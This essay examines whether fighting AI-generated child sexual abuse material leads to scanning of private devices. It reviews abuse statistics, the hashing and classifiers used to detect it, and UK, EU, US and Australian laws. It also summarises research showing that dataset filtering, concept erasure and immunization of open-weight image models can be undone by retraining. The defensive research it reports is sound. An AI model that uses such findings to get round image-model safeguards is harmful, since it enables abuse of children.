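# Does curbing AI-generated child abuse material lead to scanning of private devices and messages?

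## What is being controlled, and where can a control be placed?

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means images or video showing the sexual abuse or sexual exploitation of a child. For most of its history, making it required photographing or filming a child in person. Generative AI, which produces new pictures or video from a written request or an existing photograph, has removed that requirement. People can now make abuse images through online services, which the companies running them can supervise, or by running a downloaded model on a private computer, where nobody supervises its use.

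The unsupervised case has revived a long dispute over private communication. If no company can prevent an image from being made, and the operator of an encrypted messaging app cannot see it being sent, the only place left to check may be the phone or computer itself. Apple planned to scan its customers' photos on their phones, then abandoned the plan. The European Union has spent years negotiating over the scanning of private messages, which opponents call "chat control". In 2026, Britain proposed phones that block nude images.

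### Whose picture is it?

AI-generated CSAM is child sexual abuse material made or altered with generative AI, whether or not it shows an identifiable child. This broad definition covers material whose harm varies considerably depending on the child shown.

Some AI-generated abuse material begins with an ordinary photograph of a clothed child. Nudification tools turn the photograph into a fake nude, and many now also produce images of sexual acts, or video (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, 2025). The child is real, even if nobody has touched them, and classmates may be the ones sharing the picture. In a 2023 Spanish case, which involved 11 boys, 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward, according to *Harm without limits* (2026), a report by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), the British charity that finds abuse imagery and gets it taken down. Strangers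 also use fakes for blackmail. *Generative AI (GAI)*, a page by the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), describes offenders who ask a child for a nude image and, if refused, make a fake one and use it to extort real ones.

Other images show children who were abused years ago. Offenders train models on the old pictures to produce new scenes, often more extreme than the actual abuse. IWF analysts have found free models built from the imagery of one survivor who is now in her twenties. In December 2025 they counted 202 custom models on a single dark web forum, including some that reproduced identified victims. The new images harm people who already live with the circulation of the old ones. In a 2017 survey by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, nearly 70% of survivors constantly feared that someone who had seen the pictures would recognise them, and 30% said they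 had been recognised.

The remaining material shows no real child. It is still illegal in Britain, where the law covers AI-generated CSAM regardless of how realistic it looks or how it was made. American law is less consistent. According to the IWF, federal CSAM law applies to the production of images that depict a real child, prosecutors must use obscenity law for wholly generated ones, and one district court has held that the Constitution may protect purely private possession. The EU was still negotiating a revised directive on the subject in March 2026.

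The strongest argument for banning AI-generated abuse images that show no real child is that realistic fakes make it harder for police to tell whether a child needs rescuing. IWF says its experts can often identify a synthetic image only because they know the victim and know that the scene never took place. An exemption for synthetic images would also require prosecutors to prove that each image was made with a camera. Another argument concerns the training data. Ó Ciardha and colleagues note that a widely used public dataset of five billion images contained links to CSAM, so some models were trained partly on images of real children being abused, regardless of what those models later generated.

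Claims about behaviour are less well supported. Ó Ciardha and colleagues argue that synthetic material may normalise abuse, and may draw in people who would otherwise have held back, because it seems safe or legal. IWF cites a 2021 survey by the Finnish group Protect Children in which 44% of 5,171 respondents said that viewing CSAM had made them think about seeking contact with children, and 37% said they had sought it. The survey predates today's generators, and it cannot show that the viewing caused the contact. The rival claim that synthetic images could serve as a harmless outlet has even less support, and IWF knows of no evidence for it.

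### How much of it is there?

In 2025 IWF analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as showing realistic child sexual abuse. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 the year before. Category A, the most extreme class in the British system, accounted for 65% of the AI-generated videos, compared with 43% of the criminal videos that were not AI-generated.

IWF found 6,310 images from January to June 2026, according to the latest figures, from October. That is 40% more than the 4,512 it found in all of 2025, and nearly three times the 2025 monthly rate (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*). The new count covers only still images (InternetUA, 2026, *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році*), so it doesn't show whether video has kept growing at the same speed.

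Reports to a British service called Report Remove give a rough measure of altered photographs. The service lets under-18s ask for sexual images of themselves to be removed. In the first half of 2026 it received 420 reports in which the child believed the image was fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* notes that some of these images may have been made with ordinary editing software rather than AI.

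These numbers count what analysts found in the places they can search, not all the material that exists. IWF says it cannot see models and images that are on offline machines or passing through encrypted networks. The numbers also don't show how many children are depicted, because some creators produce large sets showing the same child. AI material remains a small part of the whole. IWF dealt with 312,030 confirmed reports of abuse imagery of every kind in 2025, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026). The exact AI share can't be calculated from these figures because a report is a different unit from an image.

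The American figures are far larger, and people have badly misread them. US companies must by law report to NCMEC's CyberTipline any suspected CSAM they become aware of on their services. The CyberTipline received 4,700 reports connected to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Taken at face value, that is a three-hundredfold rise in two years.

Most of the rise came from Amazon checking its training data. The company scanned billions of images and videos from the public web before training its models on them, removed 1,098,047 possible matches with known CSAM, and reported every one. Human reviewers later checked the matches and confirmed 4,376. Amazon retracted the other 1,093,671, which were false alarms. It repeated these figures in a letter to the US Senate in April 2026.

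Confusion over the number of reports of AI-generated abuse material began with the CyberTipline's reporting form. Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that the form had a single checkbox marked "Generative AI". Companies ticked it when a user had made an image, when a user had tried to make one, or when an engineer had found an old photograph in a dataset. Amazon told Bloomberg in January 2026 that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. By then newspapers had been writing about a flood of synthetic images for six months, and the claim had appeared in the press release for a Senate bill. It also reached the research literature. *Position*, a paper by Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) for a leading machine-learning conference, gives more than 440,000 reports of AI-generated material for the first half of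 2025, a period in which Amazon alone filed 380,000.

NCMEC has since published a breakdown for 2025.

| Subject of the report | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon's scan of training data | 1.1 million (4,376 confirmed as CSAM) |
| CSAM that other companies found in training data | over 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | over 7,000 |
| Users attempting to generate it | over 30,000 |
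| Users applying AI to an existing CSAM file, with no text request included | over 145,000 |
| Other uses, such as chat-based exploitation | over 3,000 |
| Some link to AI, role unclear | over 133,000 |

Finds in training data therefore make up about 1.11 million reports, roughly three quarters of the total, and none of them is evidence of a newly generated image. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* still counts more than 182,000 cases of people possessing, generating or trying to generate AI-generated CSAM, which is the sum of three rows of the table. The reports also miss some AI-generated material. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC staff labelled more than 158,000 files as AI-generated, while the companies that sent files in had flagged only about 11,000, so companies often fail to notice or mention that a picture is synthetic.

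### The route of a single image

Suppose someone makes an abuse image with AI, stores it, and sends it to a second person, who opens it. Different people can intervene at each step.

Model-level controls on generation can apply both before and during use. Before releasing a model, its developer can remove abuse images from the training data and test the model. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can also refuse a request, inspect the result before showing it, and report the user. With an open-weight model, anybody can download the parameters. The downloaded file still reflects the developer's earlier choices, but whoever runs the model decides whether to check requests and results. Ó Ciardha and colleagues write that no central authority can restrict a model's use after the download.

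But the user had to get the tool from somewhere. App stores, search engines, payment firms and the sites that host models can each decline to handle software built for abuse. Such refusals are distribution-level controls, as is anything a storage or social media company does about the images themselves.

If the image is then uploaded to a cloud account, the storage company can use hashing to compare it with a list of known material. A perceptual hash is a short fingerprint of a picture that stays nearly the same when the picture is resized or recompressed, so a company can recognise a listed image without keeping a copy of it. NCMEC analysts check a file at least three times before adding its hash to their shared list, and by the end of 2025 they were sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies. Hashing is worthwhile because the same images recirculate; fewer than half of the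 29.4 million images that companies reported in 2025 were unique.

Somebody has to decide how close two fingerprints must be to count as a match. Amazon chose what its spokesperson called an "over-inclusive threshold" for its training data, and got about 250 false alarms for every genuine image. Its false-positive rate, the share of lawful items wrongly flagged, was still below one in a thousand, because it had scanned billions of items and nearly all of them were lawful. In a collection like that, even a tiny false-positive rate can mean that nearly all the alarms are wrong.

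A newly generated image is not on any list of known images, so a company needs a classifier to detect it. A classifier is a model trained to estimate, from the image itself, the probability that it belongs to a category such as nudity or CSAM. Someone must again choose how high that probability has to be before the system acts.

Next the user sends the image. If the service can read its users' messages, the operator can run the same hash matching and classifiers on its servers. End-to-end encryption prevents this because the sender's device encrypts the message with keys that only the sender's and recipient's devices hold. The operator can't recover the image from the encrypted data, so neither method works on its servers. The recipient can still report the image after receiving it.

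With end-to-end encryption, a picture is readable only on the devices at either end, before encryption and after decryption. Checking it there is called client-side scanning, which is one type of endpoint-level control, a term that covers any measure on the phone or in an app. Designs differ in whether they check every stored photo or only files being sent, whether they use a list or a classifier, and who learns the result. Upload prevention, which IWF's *Preventing Child Sexual Abuse Imagery in E2EE Environments* promotes, blocks a matching file from being sent. A nudity filter can cover the screen without notifying anyone. Other designs would send a report to a company, which would pass it to the police.

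### The argument in premises

Set out in steps, the case for scanning devices runs like this:

1. Safeguards in AI models fail against open-weight models, which people can run and alter without supervision.
2. Services cannot see content under end-to-end encryption.
3. Lists of known images miss new ones, and every freshly generated image is new.
4. So only the device remains as a place to find or stop AI-generated CSAM.
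5. Scanning on the device works, and at an acceptable cost.

The conclusion is that anyone serious about curbing this material must accept the scanning of phones, computers or the messaging apps on them.

The first three premises are claims about technology. The fourth is an inference that holds only if "fail" and "miss" mean almost total failure, since a control that stops part of the traffic is still an option. It also assumes that no useful measure exists outside the three levels. The third premise limits the fifth. A list stored on a phone has the same gaps as one stored on a server, so a scanner meant for newly generated images has to rely on a classifier. "Acceptable cost" combines error rates, which researchers can measure, with the security of the device and a judgement about privacy that measurement can't settle.

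Few campaigners defend all five steps in this simple form. Much of the evidence for the first two comes from IWF, which describes open models as offenders' tool of choice and encrypted networks as a blind spot. IWF supports upload prevention, but its *AI-generated child sexual abuse* (2026) also calls for compulsory testing of AI systems before they reach the market, which would make little sense if controls on models achieved nothing.

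## How much can be stopped inside the AI model?

Developers can choose from several safeguards for an AI model, and letting people download the model doesn't affect them all in the same way. The case for scanning devices, however, begins with the premise that safeguards in the model fail once people can download it.

### From the training data to the user's account

Developers can start by cleaning the training data. They can skip websites that host CSAM, check the images they collect against lists of known material, and run a classifier over the rest. Cleaning keeps a model from learning directly from pictures of abuse, and it spares the children in those pictures from having them used again.

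Removing abuse images from the training data doesn't make a model safe, because image models can combine things they learned separately. A model trained on pictures of astronauts and pictures of horses can draw an astronaut on a horse. Similarly, a model trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult pornography may be able to produce abuse images even if its training data contained none. Some child-safety groups therefore recommend removing a whole concept from the data. Thorn, an American non-profit that builds software to detect abuse material, and the group All Tech Is Human ask developers to take images of children out of any dataset that includes adult sexual content. OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow these recommendations, according to *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025).

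After a model is built, some developers train it further to refuse certain requests. Others use concept erasure, which alters the model's parameters so that it no longer produces a chosen subject. Filters on requests and finished pictures are separate software outside the model.

The last safeguard is to monitor what customers upload and request. OpenAI compares uploads with hashes of known CSAM and runs Thorn's classifier to look for new material. It reports uploads of CSAM and requests for it to NCMEC, and bans the accounts involved. In a letter to a US senator, OpenAI said it also checks nearly all image uploads against the hashes in Take It Down, an NCMEC service for people who want intimate pictures of themselves as minors blocked. Runway's *Our Approach to Child Safety* describes a similar system for video models, with classifiers that look for attempts as well as finished material.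 Monitoring can also extend to other companies' products. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* tells developers using its models to link every upload to a user and to send an identifier with each request.

None of this requires breaking encryption or searching anyone's phone, since an AI service has to read a request to carry it out. It is still surveillance of conversations that many users probably think of as private, and there is a lot of it. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC for the first half of 2026. This isn't a count of offenders, because OpenAI says it may file several reports about the same user or picture. The total also doesn't separate people who uploaded existing material from people who tried to create new material.

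Downloading a model removes the outer layers first:

| Safeguard | What remains after a download |
|---|---|
| Cleaning the training data | The model still lacks what its developer left out, until someone retrains it |
| Removing a whole concept from the data | The same |
| Refusals and concept erasure | They work at first, but retraining can undo them |
| Filters on requests and pictures | Nothing, if the user switches them off |
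| Monitoring, bans and reports | Nothing, because the developer can't see what the user does |

### Taking children out of the training data

Removing a concept from the training data looks like the safeguard most likely to keep working after someone downloads the model, because the model was never trained to produce that concept. Creţu and colleagues tested this approach in a study accepted for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. They removed children rather than sexual content because "under 18" is a clearer category than "sexually explicit". An earlier team had removed all people from its training data, which stopped the model from producing people, but few customers would want such a model.

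They borrowed their definition of success from cryptography. Cryptographers often describe security as a game that an attacker should almost never win. In this version, the attacker may first retrain the model. The attacker then chooses a request and the random noise from which the model builds its picture, and generates one image. The attacker wins if the image has the properties they wanted, which can include the apparent age of the child, photographic realism or a likeness to a particular person. Because attackers may want different properties, the same model can be secure against one and insecure against another.

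Nobody can try every possible request, so the researchers measured difficulty instead. Let r be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the chance that n of them all fail is (1 − r)^n. The difficulty is the smallest n for which

1 − (1 − r)^n ≥ α

where α is the probability of success that the attacker wants, which the study set at 0.95. Take r = 0.25. Ten attempts give 1 − 0.75^10, or 94.4%, which falls just short. Eleven give 95.8%, so n = 11.

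Eleven attempts take a few minutes. Even a much larger n might not help on a private computer, where each picture takes seconds and nobody monitors the number of attempts. If only one attempt in 10,000 succeeded, n would be about 30,000. At three seconds a picture, those attempts would take 25 hours, though someone would still have to sort through the results. Creţu and colleagues therefore set a different target for open-weight models: retraining the model to do the forbidden task should cost about as much as building a new one from scratch.

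On a closed service, the same arithmetic works against the attacker. Suppose the company's filters detect only one illegal request in five. The chance that all eleven requests get through undetected is 0.8^11, or about 9%, and the company needs to detect only one to ban the account and file a report. Real filters will do worse because their mistakes aren't independent, and a banned user may come back under a new name. But the company can study the attempts it detects and improve its filters. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this because it never sees the attempts.

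To remove pictures of children from a dataset, a developer first has to find them. Creţu and colleagues compared more than 20 detectors on two sets of labelled pictures, one of 10,000 and one of 2,000. Some detectors estimated age from faces, some looked for words such as "toddler" in the captions, and some asked an AI model about the picture. The best detector combined an AI model with a long list of words for children, and found 93.9% of the pictures that contained a child. It also wrongly flagged 35% of the pictures without a child, and only about a third of all the pictures it flagged showed one.

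A filter that detects 94% of pictures of children would still leave millions of them in a dataset of billions of images. The study's training sets were far smaller, but the filter left about 9,800 pictures of children in one and 519,000 in the other. It also removed more than a quarter of all the images in each.

The researchers then trained models from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered data. They couldn't legally or ethically ask the models for CSAM, so they asked for a child wearing glasses. The glasses stood in for sexual content as a second concept that changes how a child looks. Paid raters judged whether each picture matched the request.

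Filtering made the task harder, but it was still easy. An attacker needed between 7 and 12 prompts for a 95% chance of success, depending on the dataset and how the researchers chose their prompts. Twelve prompts correspond to a success rate of 22% to 24% per attempt, close to the worked example. Filtering had a larger effect on age. Raters judged the children generated by the unfiltered models to be seven or eight years old on average, and those generated by the filtered models to be about 15.

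Further training undid most of the effect of filtering. After the researchers retrained the filtered models on ordinary pictures of children, the model built on the larger dataset needed no more prompts than its unfiltered counterpart, and the other needed one more. The average apparent age dropped to 10 or 11. When the researchers adapted models to one particular child's appearance, filtering made no measurable difference, although that test involved only three children and five raters.

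Even perfect filtering of a model's training data doesn't stop someone who can retrain the model. Researchers tested this with a Pokémon character that was completely missing from an existing model's training data because it first appeared after the model was trained. None of their prompts produced the character. After they trained the model further on pictures of the character, 87 of 100 generated images showed it wearing glasses.

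Filtering also damaged abilities it wasn't meant to remove. On one dataset, the filtered model was worse at drawing playgrounds, presumably because most pictures of playgrounds had children in them. Mothers looked older on both datasets, and on one, women looked more like paintings than photographs. A filter with fewer false positives fixed some of these problems and caused others.

Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering images of children out of the training data gives closed models limited protection and open-weight models none. The claim about open-weight models is a little too strong. It holds for a person who retrains the model, but someone who downloads it and uses it unchanged faces the same modest obstacle as the user of an unmonitored closed model. The researchers also tested the filter alone, whereas a closed service would combine it with other safeguards. Their stand-in for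 CSAM was a clothed child wearing glasses. They acknowledge that CSAM is more complicated, so a filter might work better or worse against it. Some of the children left in the data presumably wore glasses already, which would have made the combination easier to learn.

### Harmless stand-ins and the law

An experiment by Kale and colleagues avoids that last problem. They trained small models on portraits of about 4,000 celebrities with blonde hair and no glasses, and a varying number with glasses but not blonde hair. No training picture showed both, but the models still produced images of blonde people in glasses.

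How often they did so depended heavily on the number of examples. With 750 pictures of people in glasses, about 0.1% of the output combined the two features, and with 1,000 it was 1.5%. That increase cuts the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of success from about 3,000 to about 200. This is encouraging for data cleaning, because a developer who removes enough of the pictures might make the combination much rarer without finding every one.

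The threshold mostly applies when nobody is steering the model towards the combination. In a second version of the experiment, with black hair, the researchers did steer the models, which then succeeded around 9% of the time with 64 pictures of people in glasses and 27% of the time with 250. Removing enough pictures to make accidental combinations rare may therefore do much less to stop a person who is trying to get one. These were small models making small pictures, and nobody knows where the threshold lies for a commercial model.

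Both teams studied eyewear because intentionally generating CSAM is illegal in the United States, even to test whether a model can do it. Kale and colleagues write that AI developers can use hashes of CSAM but, with narrow exceptions, can't look at the material or train on it, while hotlines such as NCMEC can hold it and train detectors on it but can't generate it. They add that police can do all of these things but may lack the money or technical skill. Developers therefore either test a harmless substitute or skip the test. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* asks American states for a "safe harbor" for good-faith work on preventing CSAM, which would affect laws about safety testing.

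Most published research on how well these safeguards work, whether favourable or not, concerns stand-ins for abuse material, such as glasses and artists' styles, so the argument is hard to settle with evidence.

### Can a downloaded model resist retraining?

People value open-weight models largely because they can retrain them, for instance to draw in a house style or to show a particular product. Kale and colleagues want a model that accepts this kind of retraining but resists retraining on CSAM. It would also have to resist learning about children and adult sexual content together, while still being able to learn about either one separately. They list this among the most pressing open problems because most AI-generated abuse material comes from open models. The law is an obstacle here too, because methods for blocking a harmful skill usually require the developer to train on examples of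 it.

The main line of research is called model immunization. Before releasing a model, the developer simulates an attacker who retrains it, then adjusts the parameters so that the simulated retraining works poorly. *Patronus* (2025) applies this idea to the part of an image model that turns internal data into a visible picture. Even after malicious retraining, that part is supposed to produce blank images instead of unsafe ones.

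Immunization seems to work mainly against the kind of retraining the developer simulated. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, tested four methods. The forbidden skills in their tests included imitating artists' styles and recognising car models. Even when the retraining matched the simulation, two of the methods reduced the resemblance to an artist's style by only about 18% to 40%. When the retraining differed, the protection shrank substantially, and in some cases the immunized model relearned the skill as well as an ordinary model did. Preparing for some of those differences in advance didn't solve the problem. The researchers warn that the original tests of immunization may have given developers a false sense of security.

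The evidence is more encouraging for accidental recovery, in which an erased concept comes back because a user has retrained the model for an unrelated purpose. *Erased but Recoverable* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the problem to the model's attention heads, small components that determine which pieces of information influence one another. Some heads barely change during ordinary retraining, and after an erasure they tend to drift back towards their original behaviour. The team's method, SHACE, identifies those heads and leaves them unchanged, so that the erasure takes place in other parts of the model. With SHACE, erased concepts returned less readily than under earlier methods, across several kinds of retraining.

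SHACE could keep a hobbyist's harmless retraining project from reviving an ability that the developer had removed. But it was designed for retraining unrelated to the erased concept, not for deliberate attempts to restore it. As of November 2026, these studies give developers a way to make retraining less reliable or more expensive, but no dependable way to prevent it.

### Casual users and determined ones

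*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) argues that safeguards in open-weight models are still useful even if one company releases an unsafe model. It calls the opposing view the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument. The history of image generators gives the paper's position some support.

In April 2022 OpenAI released DALL-E 2, an image generator that ran only on the company's servers. OpenAI had filtered sexual content out of the training data, checked prompts and pictures, required users to register, and suspended suspicious accounts. Four months later another developer released a capable open-weight model, trained on loosely filtered web data and supplied with a filter that users could turn off. Researchers got some sexual images out of DALL-E 2, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it on a large scale to make fake sexual images of particular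 people, while versions of the open model became standard tools for making them. Keeping a model on a company's servers isn't enough by itself to prevent such misuse, as the mass production of sexualised images with xAI's Grok showed in the winter of 2025–26.

The same open-weight family provides a rough test of data filtering. Its developer trained the first generation on data that included sexual content, filtered such content out for the second and, Kamachee and colleagues believe, put it back for the third. They searched for sexual images made with each generation on a large site where people share models and pictures, and found more than 179,000 results for the first, 128 for the second and more than 300,000 for the third.

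| Generation | Adapted versions labelled sexual | Number for each non-sexual version |
|---|---|---|
| First (sexual content in the data) | 37,075 | 0.49 |
| Second (sexual content filtered out) | 186 | 0.20 |
| Third (filtering apparently dropped) | 19,015 | 0.69 |

Sexual use still fell by around 60% relative to other uses after filtering. The roughly 200-fold drop in the first column of numbers greatly overstates the effect of filtering, because the second generation was unpopular for every purpose. Judging by its ratio, it had only some 900 non-sexual versions, compared with about 76,000 for the first. Kamachee and colleagues caution that changes in the model's design or in users' tastes may account for part of the 60% drop. The figures also cover sexual content in general, most of it presumably showing adults, so they are indirect evidence about CSAM.

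Filtering may be one reason the second generation was so unpopular. Users complained online that it was no good for sexual images, and some said people had abandoned it for that reason. They could do so easily because the first generation was still available. The strongest point in favour of the cat-out-of-the-bag argument is that a safeguard in a new model can't remove an old model from anyone's hard drive, and may push some users back to the old one. But the old model doesn't improve, so people who want better pictures or video eventually have to move to newer ones.

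For casual users, a modest obstacle may be enough. Kamachee and colleagues point out that many people who make fake sexual images are teenagers with little technical skill. If a boy wants to humiliate a classmate and his usual AI service refuses, and may report him, he would have to find another tool or learn to retrain a model. Some will do that, but how many give up is unknown. Kamachee and colleagues draw their evidence from film and music piracy, where removing links from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%. That figure doesn't carry over directly, because someone who can't find a pirated film can buy it, while abuse images have no legal substitute. It does show that a little extra effort often deters people, even when the forbidden thing is still available.

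Determined offenders are harder to stop. Creţu and colleagues argue that developers should expect them to be highly motivated, to share costs and techniques, and to be willing to wait. Someone who already risks prison to obtain abuse material won't be put off by having to write a dozen prompts, and may accept days of computing as safer than looking for photographs of real abuse. The first premise of the case for scanning is correct for this group. Nothing in the current research would reliably stop a skilled person with a downloaded model, and no developer would know that the model had been misused.

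Still, developers of open-weight models have hardly tested how much safeguards can do. Kamachee and colleagues reviewed the technical reports for ten popular open-weight video generators. One report had a single sentence on filtering sexual content from the training data, and one described testing for sexual content and CSAM. None mentioned protecting the model against retraining or testing what it could do afterwards. The researchers wrote to all ten developers and received one short reply, which said that the company had done some filtering and testing but gave no details. Companies may do more than they publish, but developers of open-weight video models never reported using many of the safeguards that are said to fail in them.

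## Do laws against AI abuse tools require scanning of private devices?

A law could require developers of open-weight models to use more safeguards than they do now, but it would be useful only if authorities could detect violations. If they could do that only by reading private messages or searching phones, laws against AI abuse tools would indirectly lead to scanning. Under most of these laws, however, authorities can start from more ordinary evidence, such as a product on sale or a complaint from a victim.

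| Law | Whom it binds | How a breach is likely to come to light |
|---|---|---|
| British ban on CSAM generators | Anyone who makes, possesses or supplies one | Police investigate a suspect or a seller |
| British ban on nudification tools | Makers and suppliers | Somebody advertises or sells the tool |
| EU ban on both kinds of tool | Companies and professional users | A regulator examines the product |
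| US Take It Down Act | People who publish intimate images, and platforms that carry them | A victim asks a platform to remove a picture |
| Australian online safety standards | Online services, including AI services and messaging apps | The regulator receives a complaint or demands information |

### Britain's ban on CSAM generators

British law already covered AI-generated CSAM, but it was not a crime to own a model tuned to produce it. Offenders sell such models to each other, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet on child sexual abuse material. IWF found one web page with links to models of 128 named victims.

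The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law at the end of April, is meant to close this gap. Section 72 makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "thing" for creating CSAM. A thing can be a program, a file or an online service. The maximum sentence is five years, and company directors who consent to or connive in the offence are also guilty.

Whether the new offence applies depends largely on what a tool is made or adapted for. Someone who tunes a model on abuse images has adapted it for making CSAM, but a company that releases a general-purpose image model has not, even if it did no filtering or testing. According to the factsheet, the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". It therefore punishes people who remove or defeat safeguards but doesn't require anyone to install them.

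Similarly, a hosting company commits no offence if it didn't know that a file it stored for a user was a CSAM generator and removes it promptly on finding out. This section of the law doesn't require the company to search for such files.

The offence also doesn't seem to have taken effect. Section 72 starts on a day a minister chooses, and the version of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* dated 25 August still marked it as not in force. A Ministry of Justice notice about newly started offences, which Powell's *MOJ circular* summarised on 9 November, doesn't include it either.

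The ban on possession is the part of this law that could lead to searches of private devices, since someone can keep a model file on a hard drive without anyone else knowing. Police might find it after arresting the owner for something else, or by tracing a seller's customers. The Act provides for scanning devices only at the border. An officer who reasonably suspects that a traveller is carrying CSAM can require them to unlock a phone or laptop. Software then compares the contents with the police database of known abuse images, which takes about 15 seconds. Refusing without a reasonable excuse is an offence, and officers can then seize the device and copy everything on it.

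This power is intrusive, but it is used to search a suspect. It is also badly suited to AI-generated material, because the software recognises only known images and wouldn't detect a model that produces new ones. In trials, officers examined 44 devices with their owners' consent. About 70% yielded useful intelligence, a third of which concerned child protection, or roughly ten devices. About 20% of the people asked refused. A sample this small, and limited to people who agreed, can't show what the scan would find among travellers in general.

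Another part of the Act deals with the legal obstacle to testing models, as the Home Office minister Lord Hanson explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies* (2025). The government can now make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to specified offences involving CSAM, extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. According to the factsheet, it could also let approved organisations possess CSAM generators to study them. This could produce direct evidence, which researchers working with glasses and cartoon characters have lacked. Such testing requires access to models, not to anyone's messages. However, this part of the Act only permits testing, whereas the IWF wants it to be compulsory before models are released.

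### Nudification tools in Britain and the EU

Britain's ban on nudification tools has been in force since 29 June 2026. Under section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply a generator of fake intimate images is an offence with a maximum sentence of three years. The section does not criminalise possession, so the ban alone gives police no reason to search a customer's phone.

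Calling a product a fashion app doesn't protect its seller, because the test is whether a reasonable person, looking at all the circumstances, would conclude that it was for making purported intimate images. The accused has a defence if they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent its use on people who hadn't consented. Unlike the ban on CSAM generators, this defence gives companies a reason to install safeguards. The courts will have to settle how far the law applies to general-purpose AI. The Home Office published its guidance for police, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), only in October.

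Hanson and Levitt's *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026) shows that the ban takes its definition of a fake intimate image from an existing offence that concerns pictures of adults. Fake nudes of children already count as CSAM, and taking the software off the market protects children as well as adults, because a tool that undresses adults will often work on a photograph of a 14-year-old.

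The EU added its bans to the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence. The European Parliament adopted the amending regulation on 16 June 2026 and the Council, which represents the member states, endorsed it on 29 June, according to CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026). The bans have applied only since 2 December, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*, so nobody can yet say how well they work.

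The EU AI Act's bans on AI abuse tools cover systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without consent, and systems that generate CSAM. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the bans aren't limited to systems designed for those purposes, and that national law can still excuse people who have a legal right to produce the material. The Act binds companies worldwide that put AI on the EU market, including importers and distributors (Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*). Fines for breaking one of its prohibitions can reach 7% of worldwide turnover.

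The AI Act's exemption for free and open-source software doesn't extend to prohibited practices, so a developer can't avoid the bans by giving a system away. But the Act distinguishes an AI system from the model inside it, and an open-weight model released as a bare file of parameters may not count as a system until somebody builds one around it. The Act also excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Someone who makes abuse images at home commits a crime under national law but is outside the authority of the AI Act's regulators.

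Another EU proposal, the recast Child Sexual Abuse Directive, would set out what member states' criminal laws must achieve. The European Commission proposed it in February 2024, partly to make clear that AI-generated material is illegal, and the Parliament voted in June 2025 to extend it to AI systems designed to produce CSAM. Negotiations were still going on in March 2026, and in October the IWF was again pressing the EU to act. Police and courts would enforce the directive as they enforce other criminal law. The EU's dispute about scanning private messages concerns a separate regulation on detecting abuse material.

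### Removal in 48 hours

The US Take It Down Act, signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including AI fakes, but does not restrict the tools used to make them. The maximum sentence is three years in prison where the victim is a minor. Victims can also ask platforms to remove images. Since 19 May 2026, a platform has had 48 hours to do so after a valid request, and must make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies it knows about. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces this duty.

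The duty covers services open to the public that mainly provide a forum for users' content. Internet access providers and email are exempt, as are sites that mostly publish material they choose themselves, such as a newspaper with a comments section. Encrypted messaging is not exempt, and the definition of users' content includes messages. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, warned before the vote that this could pressure encrypted services to start monitoring their users.

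The Act's text doesn't require monitoring, though the worry that it might is reasonable. A platform's duty begins when a victim identifies a picture and says where it is, and an operator that can't read messages can't know whether they contain identical copies. Congress could have settled the matter with an explicit exemption but didn't include one. For children, the Act's more serious weakness is that a victim has to know the picture exists, and a girl whose classmates share a fake in a private group may be the last to find out.

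Britain's new Act also sets a 48-hour limit for intimate images, extends online safety duties to AI chatbots (UKTN's *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026)), and adds personal criminal liability for people who fail to comply (Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026)). Other British rules require certain services to report the child abuse material they detect to the National Crime Agency (Digital Watch's *National Crime Agency to receive CSEA reports*). A duty to report detected material doesn't require a company to search for it, but Britain is adding duties that do for some platforms. In November 2026 Ofcom, the British communications regulator, proposed tougher rules on CSAM, including AI-generated material, with fines of up to 10% of global revenue (IBTimes UK's *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules* (2026)). Ofcom can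 also order the scanning of private messages under the Online Safety Act 2023, but the bans on AI tools don't depend on that separate power.

### Australia's clause on encryption

Australia has dealt with encryption more openly. Two industry standards have been in force since 22 December 2024. One covers messaging apps and email, and the other covers websites, file storage, generative AI services and sites that distribute AI models. The eSafety Commissioner, the national online safety regulator, can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million for breaches.

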